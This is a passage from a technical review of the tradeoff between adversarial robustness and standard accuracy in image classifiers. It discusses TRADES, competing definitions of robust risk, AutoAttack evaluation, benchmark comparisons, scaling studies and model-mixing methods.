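More data does not always narrow the difference between robust and ordinary models. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove this for Gaussian classes under l-infinity attack in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*. Their learner minimises a linear loss, -y(w·x), with every weight kept between -W and W.

This makes the solution simple. For each coordinate, let u be the average of the training values multiplied by their labels. Ordinary training sets the weight to W or -W, whichever has the sign of u. Robust training does the same if |u| is larger than ε and otherwise sets the weight to zero. For a coordinate with mean μ > 0, the expected difference in test loss is therefore

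Wμ × [ Pr(0 < u < ε) - Pr(-ε < u < 0) ]

If ε is larger than μ, u settles between 0 and ε as data accumulates, and the difference grows towards Wμ. If ε is smaller than μ, the difference grows at first but vanishes as u eventually exceeds ε. With μ = 1, W = 1, noise of standard deviation 2 and ε = 0.5, the difference is 0.01 after one example, peaks at 0.12 after about 14, and falls to 0.02 after 64. With very few examples both models are poor, so they can't differ much. The ordinary model then improves first, and the robust one catches up.

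This may explain why adversarial training fell behind in standard accuracy as Tsipras and colleagues added images, but caught up in the experiments by Raghunathan and colleagues. Both results could be stages of the same curve. But the model doesn't reproduce the advantage of adversarial training that Tsipras and colleagues saw with few images, because the difference here is never negative.

The gap never closes only when the budget is large enough to erase a feature completely, so it comes from the weak-feature conflict in the data rather than a problem of learning. This gap is also in linear loss, not in the share of inputs misclassified. If all the means are equal and larger than ε, for instance, the robust and ordinary models have identical accuracy in the limit, but before that a difference in loss can correspond to a much smaller difference in accuracy. A follow-up, *The Curious Case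 of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), examines the robust model's own test loss and finds that more data can lower it, raise it, or raise it temporarily between two periods of improvement.

### Hard examples

Which examples one adds may matter as much as how many. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, rank the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassify them during training. They then remove 10,000 of the 50,000 images before adversarial training:

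| Images removed | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 51.8% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.3% | 49.7% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.7% | 53.4% |

Removing the hardest images from training makes the network more robust but less accurate on unchanged images. Ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest images reaches 77.6% standard accuracy, almost as much as training on the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the hardest images reaches 19.9% standard accuracy and 8.7% robust accuracy, the latter below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. On the easiest images, it reaches 61.6% standard accuracy and 39.6% robust accuracy.

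Lee and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can only memorise the hard images. Their evidence is that a network has almost perfect robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images if it trains on them and almost none if it doesn't. Selection explains part of this difference, since they chose images that networks get wrong. Their theorems add little, because they rest on the assumption that hard images contain no robust features.

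The experiments are more convincing, but they don't clearly favour the limited-data view. Hard images may contain robust features that 10,000 examples are too few to reveal, or they may contain only weak features that an attacker can erase. In the second case, no amount of data would remove the loss of standard accuracy on these images.

### TRADES and its weighting parameter

Since training methods can't yet achieve both goals fully, some let the user choose between them. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an exact split of the robust risk:

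robust risk = standard risk + boundary error

The boundary error is the probability that an input is classified correctly but lies within ε of the decision boundary, so that an attacker can push it across. In the Gaussian example with a 20% minority, the Bayes classifier's robust risk of 20.8% consists of 11.2% standard risk and 9.6% boundary error. The optimal robust classifier has a standard risk of 13.7% and a boundary error of 4.9%.

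Their training method, TRADES, replaces both parts with smooth losses and minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ))

Here f(x) is the network's class scores. The first term rewards correct answers on unchanged inputs. The second penalises any change in the scores under attack, whether or not the original answer was right, so it can also use unlabelled data. Adversarial training, by contrast, has no separate term for standard accuracy.

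The weight 1/λ sets the exchange rate. Near zero it gives ordinary training, and a very large weight favours a classifier that always gives the same answer. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031, Zhang and colleagues obtained these results from one type of network:

| Weight 1/λ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
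| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 raises robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers standard accuracy by about 4. Increasing it further to 5 raises robust accuracy by only 6 more points and lowers standard accuracy by more than 5. The frontier for unequal Gaussian classes shows the same diminishing returns. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, varying the weight from 0.1 to 5 changed standard accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

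The CIFAR-10 table shows what one method achieves with one network and 50,000 images, so it does not directly measure the conflict in the data. When Raghunathan and colleagues added unlabelled images to TRADES, standard accuracy rose from 84.0% to 89.7% and robust accuracy from 55.4% to 63.1%. Both the original and improved results used a larger network than the one in the table. More training images would not change a limit set by the distribution, so at least part of the tradeoff in such tables comes from learning.

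Zhang and colleagues also give an example of a conflict that no amount of data can remove. Inputs are spread evenly over a line divided into strips of width ε, with the two classes alternating. The Bayes classifier has a standard risk of zero, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its robust risk is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a standard and robust risk of 50%. The separation argument doesn't apply because it requires a gap between the classes, and these classes touch, although they don't overlap.

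### How far a robust boundary can move

The remaining possibility is that classes overlap or touch, but a sufficiently flexible classifier loses little accuracy by being robust. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, prove a result of this kind for two classes and any norm. They consider all possible classifiers and ask how far the optimal robust boundary can lie from the Bayes boundary.

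Within any bounded region, the distance is at most proportional to ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most proportional to √ε if it has corners. The theorem assumes that the densities of the two classes, weighted by class size, are continuous and are equal on the Bayes boundary, and that the difference between these weighted densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from that boundary.

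At a nearly flat robust boundary, the density of one class at a distance ε on one side must balance the density of the other class at a distance ε on the other side. Densities change little over such a short distance, so at the boundary itself they differ by an amount of order ε. By assumption, a difference this small occurs only within a distance of order ε from the Bayes boundary, so the robust boundary must lie within that distance.

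The robust classifier can do better at a corner of the boundary by cutting off the tip. Removing a tip of size r shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r and removes robust errors of order εr. It also misclassifies an area of order r² in which the densities differ by about r, adding ordinary errors of order r³. The two effects balance when r is of order √ε.

An earlier bound by the first two of these researchers was proportional to ε^(1/(d + 2)), where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, so dividing the budget ε by 100 would reduce that bound by only 0.15%.

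The distance in the theorem can be converted into a loss of standard accuracy. Moving a smooth boundary by a distance of order ε changes the predicted class in a strip of that width, where the densities differ by at most order ε. The loss of standard accuracy in a bounded region is therefore of order ε², in line with the small-budget results for weak features. If the boundary has corners, the loss is at most of order ε.

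These results apply to small budgets. Morris and colleagues state their bounds for every ε up to 1, but this can't be right in general, because for Gaussian classes with an 80:20 split and |μ| = 1, the robust boundary goes to infinity as ε approaches 1. For a smooth boundary, the constant in the bound also grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, so for a colour image with a budget of 8/255, the bound may well be larger than the whole range of pixel values.

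The theorem's assumptions also exclude the separated classes that the limited-data view starts from, because the two densities must meet at a nonzero value at the boundary. The theorem thus complements the separation argument by covering classes that overlap rather than classes with a gap between them.

Both arguments establish that a good classifier exists, but learning it is much harder. Morris and colleagues extend their bounds to a classifier that minimises the robust risk on a finite sample, but the number of examples these bounds require grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. For a smooth boundary, it is roughly ε to the power -2d, where ε is the budget and d is the number of coordinates, so ten coordinates and a budget of 0.1 already give about 10²⁰ examples. This number is sufficient but may not be necessary, and real photographs have far more structure than the theorem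 assumes. Still, no proof yet shows that a realistic number of photographs is enough to learn a robust classifier as accurate as an ordinary network.

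## The conflict as a result of how robustness is defined

The usual definition of robust risk counts a classifier as correct on an input only if it gives the input's original label at every point within the budget ε. This is reasonable if no allowed perturbation can change the correct answer. Where classes overlap, though, an attacker can move an input to a point where the other class is more common, and a classifier that predicts the more common class there counts as wrong. Some researchers conclude that this definition creates the conflict between standard and robust accuracy.

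### Two overlapping classes on a line

In an example from Frank, inputs lie between -1 and 1. Class +1 makes up two thirds of the data, and its density, weighted by its share, is (1 - x)/3. The weighted density of class -1 is (1 + x)/6. The two are equal at x = 1/3, so the Bayes classifier predicts +1 below 1/3 and -1 above it. Its standard risk is 22.2%.

Suppose the budget is 0.2 and the Bayes classifier correctly classifies an input of class +1 at 0.3. The attacker moves it to 0.5, where 60% of unperturbed inputs belong to class -1. The Bayes classifier now predicts -1, which is the best answer for an unperturbed input, but this input's label is still +1, so the prediction counts as an error in the robust risk. The attacker can do this to every correctly classified input within 0.2 of the boundary, which brings the Bayes classifier's robust risk to 32.1%. Moving the boundary to (1 + ε)/3,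 or 0.4, gives the lowest robust risk, 32.0%, but raises the standard risk slightly. At budgets above 0.22, the optimal robust classifier always predicts +1, and its standard risk is 33.3%.

The usual robust risk is a fixed-label risk, because it compares f(x + δ) with the original label y. The alternative is to compare f(x + δ) with the Bayes label of the perturbed point, meaning the class that the Bayes classifier g gives to that point:

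Bayes-label robust risk = Pr[ some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε gives f(x + δ) ≠ g(x + δ) ]

The Bayes classifier's prediction matches the Bayes label at every input, including perturbed ones, so its Bayes-label robust risk is zero. It also has the lowest standard risk, so under this definition of robustness the two goals don't conflict for any distribution, norm or perturbation budget.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) calls the fixed-label version "corrupted instance" risk. Its "error region" risk instead compares the prediction with the true label of the perturbed point. A third version, "prediction change" risk, measures only whether the perturbation changes the classifier's prediction, so a classifier that always gives the same answer scores perfectly. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that confusing these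 definitions has led to claims that only seem contradictory. Liu also gives a practical reason for using the fixed label, which is that the true class of a perturbed input is usually unknown.

### Counting only perturbations that keep the label

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, keep the original label but restrict the attacker. They judge perturbations by a base classifier g, which for images is human vision. A perturbation counts as adversarial only if f agrees with g on the original input, g gives the same label before and after, and f doesn't. Their adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which such a perturbation exists. It leaves out ordinary errors, so they minimise

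standard risk + λ × adversarial risk

They prove that if g is the Bayes classifier, every minimiser of this sum is also a Bayes classifier, whatever the weight λ. This is because the Bayes classifier has zero adversarial risk, so its sum equals the lowest possible standard risk, and any classifier that matches this sum must also have the lowest standard risk. They prove the same for the logistic loss, a smooth loss common in training, if the probability of class +1 differs from 1/2 by at least some fixed amount at almost every input. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) extends the first result to graphs, with an added penalty for keeping a label where the reference classifier changes it.

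On the example with ε = 0.2, the definitions rate three classifiers very differently:

| Classifier | Standard risk | Fixed-label robust risk | Bayes-label robust risk | Adversarial risk of Suggala and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier (boundary at 1/3) | 22.2% | 32.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Boundary at 0.4 | 22.3% | 32.0% | 20.5% | 8.3% |
| Always +1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 35.1% | 0% |

The first two classifiers disagree on only 2.9% of inputs, but the Bayes-label risk counts every input that an attacker can push into the region where the two disagree. The constant classifier's value of zero shows why Suggala and colleagues have to add the standard risk.

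The theorem also requires the base classifier to be the Bayes classifier. The paper's argument for this assumption is that people both label the images and judge the perturbations. If the base classifier isn't optimal, the tradeoff returns, because a large λ moves the solution towards the base classifier and away from the Bayes classifier.

### When the usual definition does no harm

Suggala and colleagues also show that the fixed label causes no conflict under a margin condition, which requires that almost no input lies within ε of a point with a different Bayes label. An attacker then can't change the Bayes classifier's answers, so the classifier's robust risk equals its standard risk, and no classifier can do better on either. The condition allows noisy labels. In their synthetic test, inputs fill two squares that are 2 apart, and 30% of the labels in each square differ from the Bayes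 label. Linear classifiers trained with l-infinity budgets up to 1 kept the optimal standard risk of 30%, but larger budgets could raise it. The separation argument for photographs therefore needs a gap only between regions with different Bayes labels, and the classes may overlap.

If the margin condition fails, they prove that fixed-label training leads away from the Bayes classifier once λ is large enough. The usual robust risk corresponds to λ = 1, which may not be large enough. For example, two equal Gaussian classes violate the condition, but the Bayes classifier still has the lowest robust risk for perturbation budgets ε below |μ|. With |μ| = 1 and ε = 0.5, a constant classifier beats it only when λ exceeds about 2.3.

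Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, bound the harm when the margin condition nearly holds. If a share a of the data lies within ε of the Bayes boundary, then

standard risk of the robust optimum ≤ its robust risk ≤ robust risk of the Bayes classifier ≤ Bayes risk + a

So the accuracy gap is at most a. They also show that a budget only slightly too large can make the two optimal classifiers disagree on half the data. They propose requiring robustness around each input only as far as the Bayes classifier's prediction stays constant. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) has a similar aim, which is to find the most robust classifier that keeps the Bayes classifier's accuracy. The choice of definition matters less at small budgets, because Morris and colleagues show that the fixed-label optimum then stays close to the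 Bayes boundary.

Suggala and colleagues also prove that ordinary training doesn't guarantee robustness even under the narrower definition. For example, suppose one coordinate has means of 3 and -3 in two equal classes, 10,000 others are pure noise, and every coordinate has variance 1. A linear classifier with weight 3 on the first coordinate and 0.01 on each of the others has a standard accuracy of 99.8%, less than 0.1 percentage points below the Bayes classifier's. An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.18 can change the linear classifier's answer on more than 99% of inputs by moving only the noise coordinates. The Bayes classifier ignores those coordinates, so all these perturbations count as adversarial under the narrower definition.

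### A different target for training

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute the conflict to the training loss. Networks output class probabilities, and the usual adversarial loss compares a network's probabilities at a perturbed point x' with the true probabilities at the original point x. If class +1 has a probability of 70% at x and 90% at x', the loss pulls the network's output at x' towards 70% instead of 90%. The true probabilities therefore don't generally minimise this loss. Pang and colleagues propose SCORE, the self-consistent robust error, which compares the network's output at x' with the true probabilities at x' and is zero when the network outputs the true probabilities.

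Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so a trainer can't minimise SCORE directly. But if the loss is a distance, the triangle inequality gives

|usual loss - C| ≤ SCORE ≤ usual loss + C

where C is the average, over inputs, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Lowering the usual loss lowers an upper limit on SCORE. Once the usual loss falls below C, however, the lower limit starts to rise, and in a one-dimensional demonstration SCORE itself rose from about that point. The standard choice of loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, isn't a distance, so they replaced it with squared error, for which a similar bound holds. In practice the method still trains on perturbed images with their original labels.

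These are their 2022 results at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 under AutoAttack, with TRADES in the first row and a million generated images added in the others:

| Network and dataset | Standard accuracy, baseline | Standard accuracy, squared error | Robust accuracy, baseline | Robust accuracy, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 81.5% | 83.8% | 49.1% | 49.6% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 86.0% | 88.6% | 60.7% | 61.0% |
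| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 86.9% | 89.0% | 63.6% | 63.4% |
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 60.5% | 65.6% | 33.5% | 33.1% |

Standard accuracy rose with almost no drop in robust accuracy, but the new loss doesn't account for the whole increase. The squared-error models trained with generated images used a weight of 3 on the robustness term of TRADES. With a weight of 6, WRN-28-10 had a standard accuracy of 86.6%, only 0.7 points above the baseline. Even the best standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about six points below that of ordinary training.

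Pang and colleagues still test with the usual fixed-label criterion, because they assume that the most probable class never changes within the perturbation budget. This is essentially the margin condition, under which the Bayes classifier already has the lowest robust risk. Their argument is therefore about a flaw in the training loss, and it does not resolve the conflict between overlapping classes. They accept that too little data can still produce a tradeoff.

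### Perturbations that change the true class

If a budget is large enough to change what an image shows, a perfectly robust classifier must get the changed image wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, demonstrate this on MNIST digits. Their program takes a digit, finds the most similar training image of another class after small rotations and shifts, and uses it to alter the digit within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 randomly chosen digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on the same new label:

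| l-infinity budget | Success of the automated attack | Success of the attack by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A second automated attack, which typically changed about 25 of a digit's 784 pixels by any amount, succeeded on 55% of digits.

One network tested on these images has a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4. It gave the original label to 96% of the automated examples at that budget, but its labels matched the human labels on only 63%. On the examples made by hand, they matched on 12%. The guarantee is correct, but it covers many images whose original label no longer fits.

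Robust training made this problem worse. On the successful automated examples at a test budget of 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five robust networks. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed less often, and even training budgets below 0.1 reduced agreement somewhat. The percentages come from a few dozen images, but the pattern was the same at both test budgets.

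This lowers accuracy on altered images, not standard accuracy. MNIST's digits are centred and cleaned up, so images like the altered ones rarely occur in the test set, and a network can be too robust without losing accuracy on it. The budget of 0.4 (102/255) is also very large, nearly 13 times the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10. For colour photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite cases where a budget of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain and one of 25/255 misled people on CIFAR-10. These budgets are still several times the usual ones for those datasets. Scaling studies that measure human accuracy on attacked images provide a more direct check at 8/255.

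There may be no single right budget, because changes of the same size can affect an image's meaning very differently. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task. Anyone with such a distance could label every image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

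Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, try to approximate one. They measure how far a perturbation moves an image towards other classes, relative to the distance at which its label would change, and estimate the directions towards those classes from training images. On an ImageNet picture of a rose hip, their measure separates noise, blur and a colour change from a perturbation of the same l-infinity norm that turns the picture into another class. They argue that perfect robust accuracy under an ordinary norm "might be neither achievable nor desirable". However, the perturbations in this example have a norm of 240/255, sixty times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, so the example is weak evidence about robust accuracy at that budget.

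### When the original label is the right one

A malicious program is still harmful after someone disguises it. If the disguise is good enough, the program's features may be more typical of harmless software, in which case the Bayes label of the altered file is "benign". Under either redefinition, a detector that lets the file through makes no adversarial error, although the attack has succeeded.

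Class imbalance makes this worse, because the Bayes label depends on class sizes. If the 20% minority in the Gaussian example (|μ| = 1, ε = 0.5) is malicious files, the Bayes classifier detects 62% of them when they are unaltered and 42% under attack. The fixed-label risk includes the additional 20% of malicious files that get through, but the redefined risks do not. If malicious files were rarer, the Bayes boundary would move further into their class, and more of them would have the Bayes label "benign" even before an attack.

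Malware researchers therefore use the fixed label. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) calls a detector robust if no allowed transformation of a program can change the detector's verdict from malicious to benign. *DMLDroid* (2025) checks that the label is fixed by comparing the behaviour of Android apps before and after an attack, and finds that over 95% of the altered apps still work and remain malicious.

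The same reasoning applies wherever the label describes something that the perturbation does not change, such as whether a payment is fraudulent or whether the patient in a tampered scan has a tumour. The label of the altered input is the better standard when the label describes the input itself. If an edit turns a favourable review into a hostile one, a program that rates tone should change its answer. For handwritten digits, the better standard depends on the use. A bank needs the amount that the customer wrote on a cheque, even if someone has altered the scan to look like another number. A program that reads pages aloud should read the digit that is now there.

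For photographs, the fixed label remains the usual choice. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines robust accuracy by the original label and measures it with AutoAttack. At the small perturbation budgets typically used, people can usually still recognize the original object, so the two standards seldom differ.

A definition of robustness must specify which perturbations to allow, as well as the right label. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compares PGD, which makes small changes throughout the detector's numerical input, with MalGuise, which alters the program file while preserving its structure. Training against MalGuise gave no robustness to PGD, and training against PGD didn't consistently help against MalGuise, even with a budget of 8/255 instead of 2/255. For these detectors, perturbations within a norm budget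 keep the correct label but don't represent attacks that alter the program file.

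## How much standard accuracy robust image classifiers lose

Robust image classifiers still make more mistakes on unchanged images than ordinary ones do, but the difference has shrunk and varies a lot between datasets. The broadest measurement is VanillaBench, in which Bunzel took 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard. He compared their standard accuracy with that of the best ordinary model for each dataset, and with that of an ordinary network of the same or a related architecture. The last three columns give the average difference in percentage points:

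| Setting | Robust models | Mean standard accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Against the best ordinary model | Against a matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | -12.0 | -7.6 | -7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | -7.7 | -3.5 | -4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | -29.5 | -17.5 | -14.0 |
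| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | -17.9 | -8.5 | -8.5 |

The best ordinary models may be more accurate because of a newer design or pretraining on a huge outside collection of images, so comparing robust models against them can overstate how much accuracy is lost to robustness. The matched comparison is fairer, but 94 of its 184 matches are approximations. Where nobody has published an ordinary accuracy for an architecture, Bunzel uses that of a related architecture, such as WRN-40-8 for the much larger WRN-70-16 (the numbers give depth and width).

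This substitution seems to have gone wrong on CIFAR-100. Bunzel puts the top model, a WRN-70-16 with 75.13% standard accuracy, 20.21 points below its match, which implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%. That is WRN-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. The largest gap, 34.48 points, also fits a reference of 95.34%. Nine of the 38 models contain a WRN-70-16, and giving them a realistic reference would lower the average loss from 17.5 points to about 14 or 15, so the 14.0-point average over the ten exact matches is more believable.

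Other features of the comparison favour the robust models. Many of them were trained on extra or generated images, while their ordinary counterparts often had only the original training set. On ImageNet, some of the ordinary accuracies come from an older training recipe, although higher ones are available. Bunzel counts two robust models with higher standard accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, one by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 (l2 attacks) and one by 0.39 on ImageNet. His discussion of the l2 results includes a third, ahead by 0.17. Both CIFAR-10 models are compared with approximate matches. The third model, a WRN-70-16, is again compared with the much smaller WRN-40-8. The third model's lead is probably due to this weak reference, since the WRN-40-8's 95.34% accuracy is below even the 96.0% of WRN-28-10.

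The loss in standard accuracy has fallen over time. On ImageNet, the robust models published in 2019 had an average standard accuracy of 62.6%, 25 points below the best ordinary model of the time. The average for those published in 2024 was 77.4%, less than 14 points below the best ordinary model.

### How AutoAttack measures robust accuracy

The robust accuracies in VanillaBench come from AutoAttack, which counts an image as robust only if none of four different attacks changes the classifier's correct answer. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four attacks and attributes AutoAttack's popularity to their variety, its fixed settings and its automatic checks that the search for adversarial examples has converged.

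Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. One raises the usual training loss. The other pushes the image towards a particular wrong class, using a loss that depends on the relative differences between class scores, so scaling the scores up or down doesn't weaken the attack. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients.

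Testing with weak attacks overstates a model's robustness because they miss perturbations that stronger attacks find. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a fast adversarial training method scored 51.3% on CIFAR-10 against 50-step PGD but only 42.4% against AutoAttack.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. *MeanSparse* (2024) modifies an adversarially trained network so that, before each activation function, values close to their average are replaced with the average itself. Small changes to those values then have no effect on the output, so the gradient there is zero and gives an attacker no direction to follow. Under AutoAttack, this raised the robust accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 network from 73.71% to 75.28%. But RobustBench also records an attack that substitutes a usable gradient for the blocked one, which lowers the figure to 73.10%, slightly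 below that of the original network. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% for the original network. So there is little sign that the modification adds robustness. VanillaBench uses the AutoAttack figures, and MeanSparse models rank as the most robust in all four of its settings.

### More and better training images

Much of the progress since 2019 has come from extra training images. A 2019 network trained with additional unlabelled photographs has 89.7% standard and 59.5% robust accuracy, according to an older copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard on Nicholas Carlini's website. By 2024 the best figures were 93.7% and 73.7%. The extra images now mostly come from diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps.

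CIFAR-100 gives a cleaner view of the effect, because RobustBench lists the same architectures with different sets of generated images:

| Network | Generated images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 1 million (2021) | 56.9% | 28.5% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million (2021) | 62.4% | 32.1% |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million (2021) | 63.6% | 34.6% |
| WRN-28-10 | 50 million (2023) | 72.6% | 38.8% |
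| WRN-70-16 | 50 million (2023) | 75.2% | 42.7% |

The 2023 results come from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), which kept almost the same training procedure as the 2021 work but used a better generator. For WRN-28-10, standard accuracy rose by ten points and robust accuracy by almost seven. An ordinary WRN-28-10 has 80.75% standard accuracy, so the loss fell from 18 points to 8. (The ordinary network had only the original 50,000 images. With the generated ones it might do better, and the loss would then be larger than 8 points.)

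This work used no outside datasets, so the generated images add no information to the original photographs and only help a network make better use of them.

*Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) finds that generated training images closely resemble images in the test set, and that the test images with the closest matches benefit most. Training on only the most similar 1% of the generated images can give about as much robustness as training on all of them. The benchmark may therefore overestimate how well these networks would do on new photographs.

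### Larger networks and a predicted ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more data and computing power could go on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality, at a budget of 8/255. They then fitted the test loss with a formula of the form

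loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. B and E also depend on the quality of the images. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink to zero and leave E, the loss that no amount of scaling removes.

The formula showed that earlier work had used networks that were too large for the number of images. With the same computing power as the previous record holder, a network less than a third of its size reached 93.1% standard accuracy and 71.6% robust accuracy, about one point above the previous robust record. A larger run set the 2024 record of 73.7% robust accuracy, with 93.7% standard accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still listed the record network first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench.

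The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times as many as the record run. An extrapolation that long could easily be wrong by a large factor, but it shows that scaling current methods won't solve the problem with any realistic amount of compute.

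To find out where the ceiling comes from, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images the record network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions and, on average, got about 64% right. If people also got right the 7,371 images the network did, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The agreement is suggestive, but three labellers from the research team are a small and unusual sample. The attack was also designed to fool the network, not people, so the figure doesn't measure human robustness.

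They classed 727 of the attacked images, about 7% of the test set, as invalid. For these images, no person gave the original label with high confidence, and at most one of the four labellers (the three people and GPT-4) gave it at all. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of that class. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

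So even at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget, the fixed-label definition accounts for part of the missing robust accuracy. It may also lower standard accuracy somewhat. In preliminary tests, attacks during training produced invalid images too, and a network trained on these images learns labels that no longer fit them.

### ImageNet at scale

Scale has brought large improvements on ImageNet, but VanillaBench is missing some of them. Its most robust ImageNet model has 62.1% robust and 78.8% standard accuracy. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained a transformer with about a billion parameters on roughly a billion web images. They report 71.0% robust accuracy under l-infinity attack and 83.9% standard accuracy, which is seven points below the standard accuracy of the best ordinary model in VanillaBench.

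Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, used generated images and larger networks to raise robust accuracy on ImageNet slightly further, to 71.5% under AutoAttack. They found that the training loss can start to oscillate at this scale, which leads to overfitting, and changed the training procedure to limit this.

Design matters as well as size. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that small design changes make a significant difference to robustness. The most notable change was in the first stage of the network, where they used a short series of convolutions, which process overlapping neighbourhoods of pixels, instead of a layer that cuts the picture into patches.

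### Combining an ordinary and a robust network

Another approach is to leave both networks as they are and combine their answers. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, give each class the score

(1 - w) × ordinary network's probability + w × robust network's probability

with a weight w between 1/2 and 1. They first round the ordinary network's probabilities, to 1 for its most likely class and 0 for every other class. When the two networks disagree, the robust one therefore prevails only if it gives its own class a probability that exceeds the one it gives to the ordinary network's class by more than (1 - w)/w. With w = 0.6, this margin is two thirds.

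The method works because robust networks are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, both on unchanged images and under attack. If the robust network misclassifies an unchanged image, its margin is usually small, so the ordinary network's answer prevails. Under attack, the ordinary network is nearly always wrong, but when the robust network is right, its margin is often large enough to outweigh the ordinary network's answer.

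MixedNUTS strengthens this pattern by transforming the robust network's class scores before turning them into probabilities. It standardises the scores, pushes low ones towards zero and raises the results to a power, which increases confidence in predictions that were already confident and reduces it in uncertain ones. The transformation has only three parameters. Bai and colleagues choose these and w by trying 512 combinations of the three parameters, aiming to keep at least 98.5% of the robust network's correct answers under attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Neither network needs further training.

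On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS raised standard accuracy from 75.2% to 83.1% and lowered robust accuracy from 42.7% to 41.8%. An earlier mixing method by some of the same researchers gained ten points of standard accuracy but lost four points of robust accuracy, and it needed an additional trained network. MixedNUTS gained less on the other datasets, removing 29% of the standard errors on CIFAR-10 and 12% on ImageNet while increasing robust errors by about 5% and 3%, respectively. Bai and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to the combined classifier. Without this change, the rounding step would block gradients much as MeanSparse does.

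The CIFAR-100 result also shows that a classifier with about 42% robust accuracy can have 83% standard accuracy. The robust network's standard accuracy was eight points lower, but the data did not make that loss unavoidable. The comparison doesn't show that mixing makes better use of the same images, because the ordinary network had extra training data.

### Recent training methods

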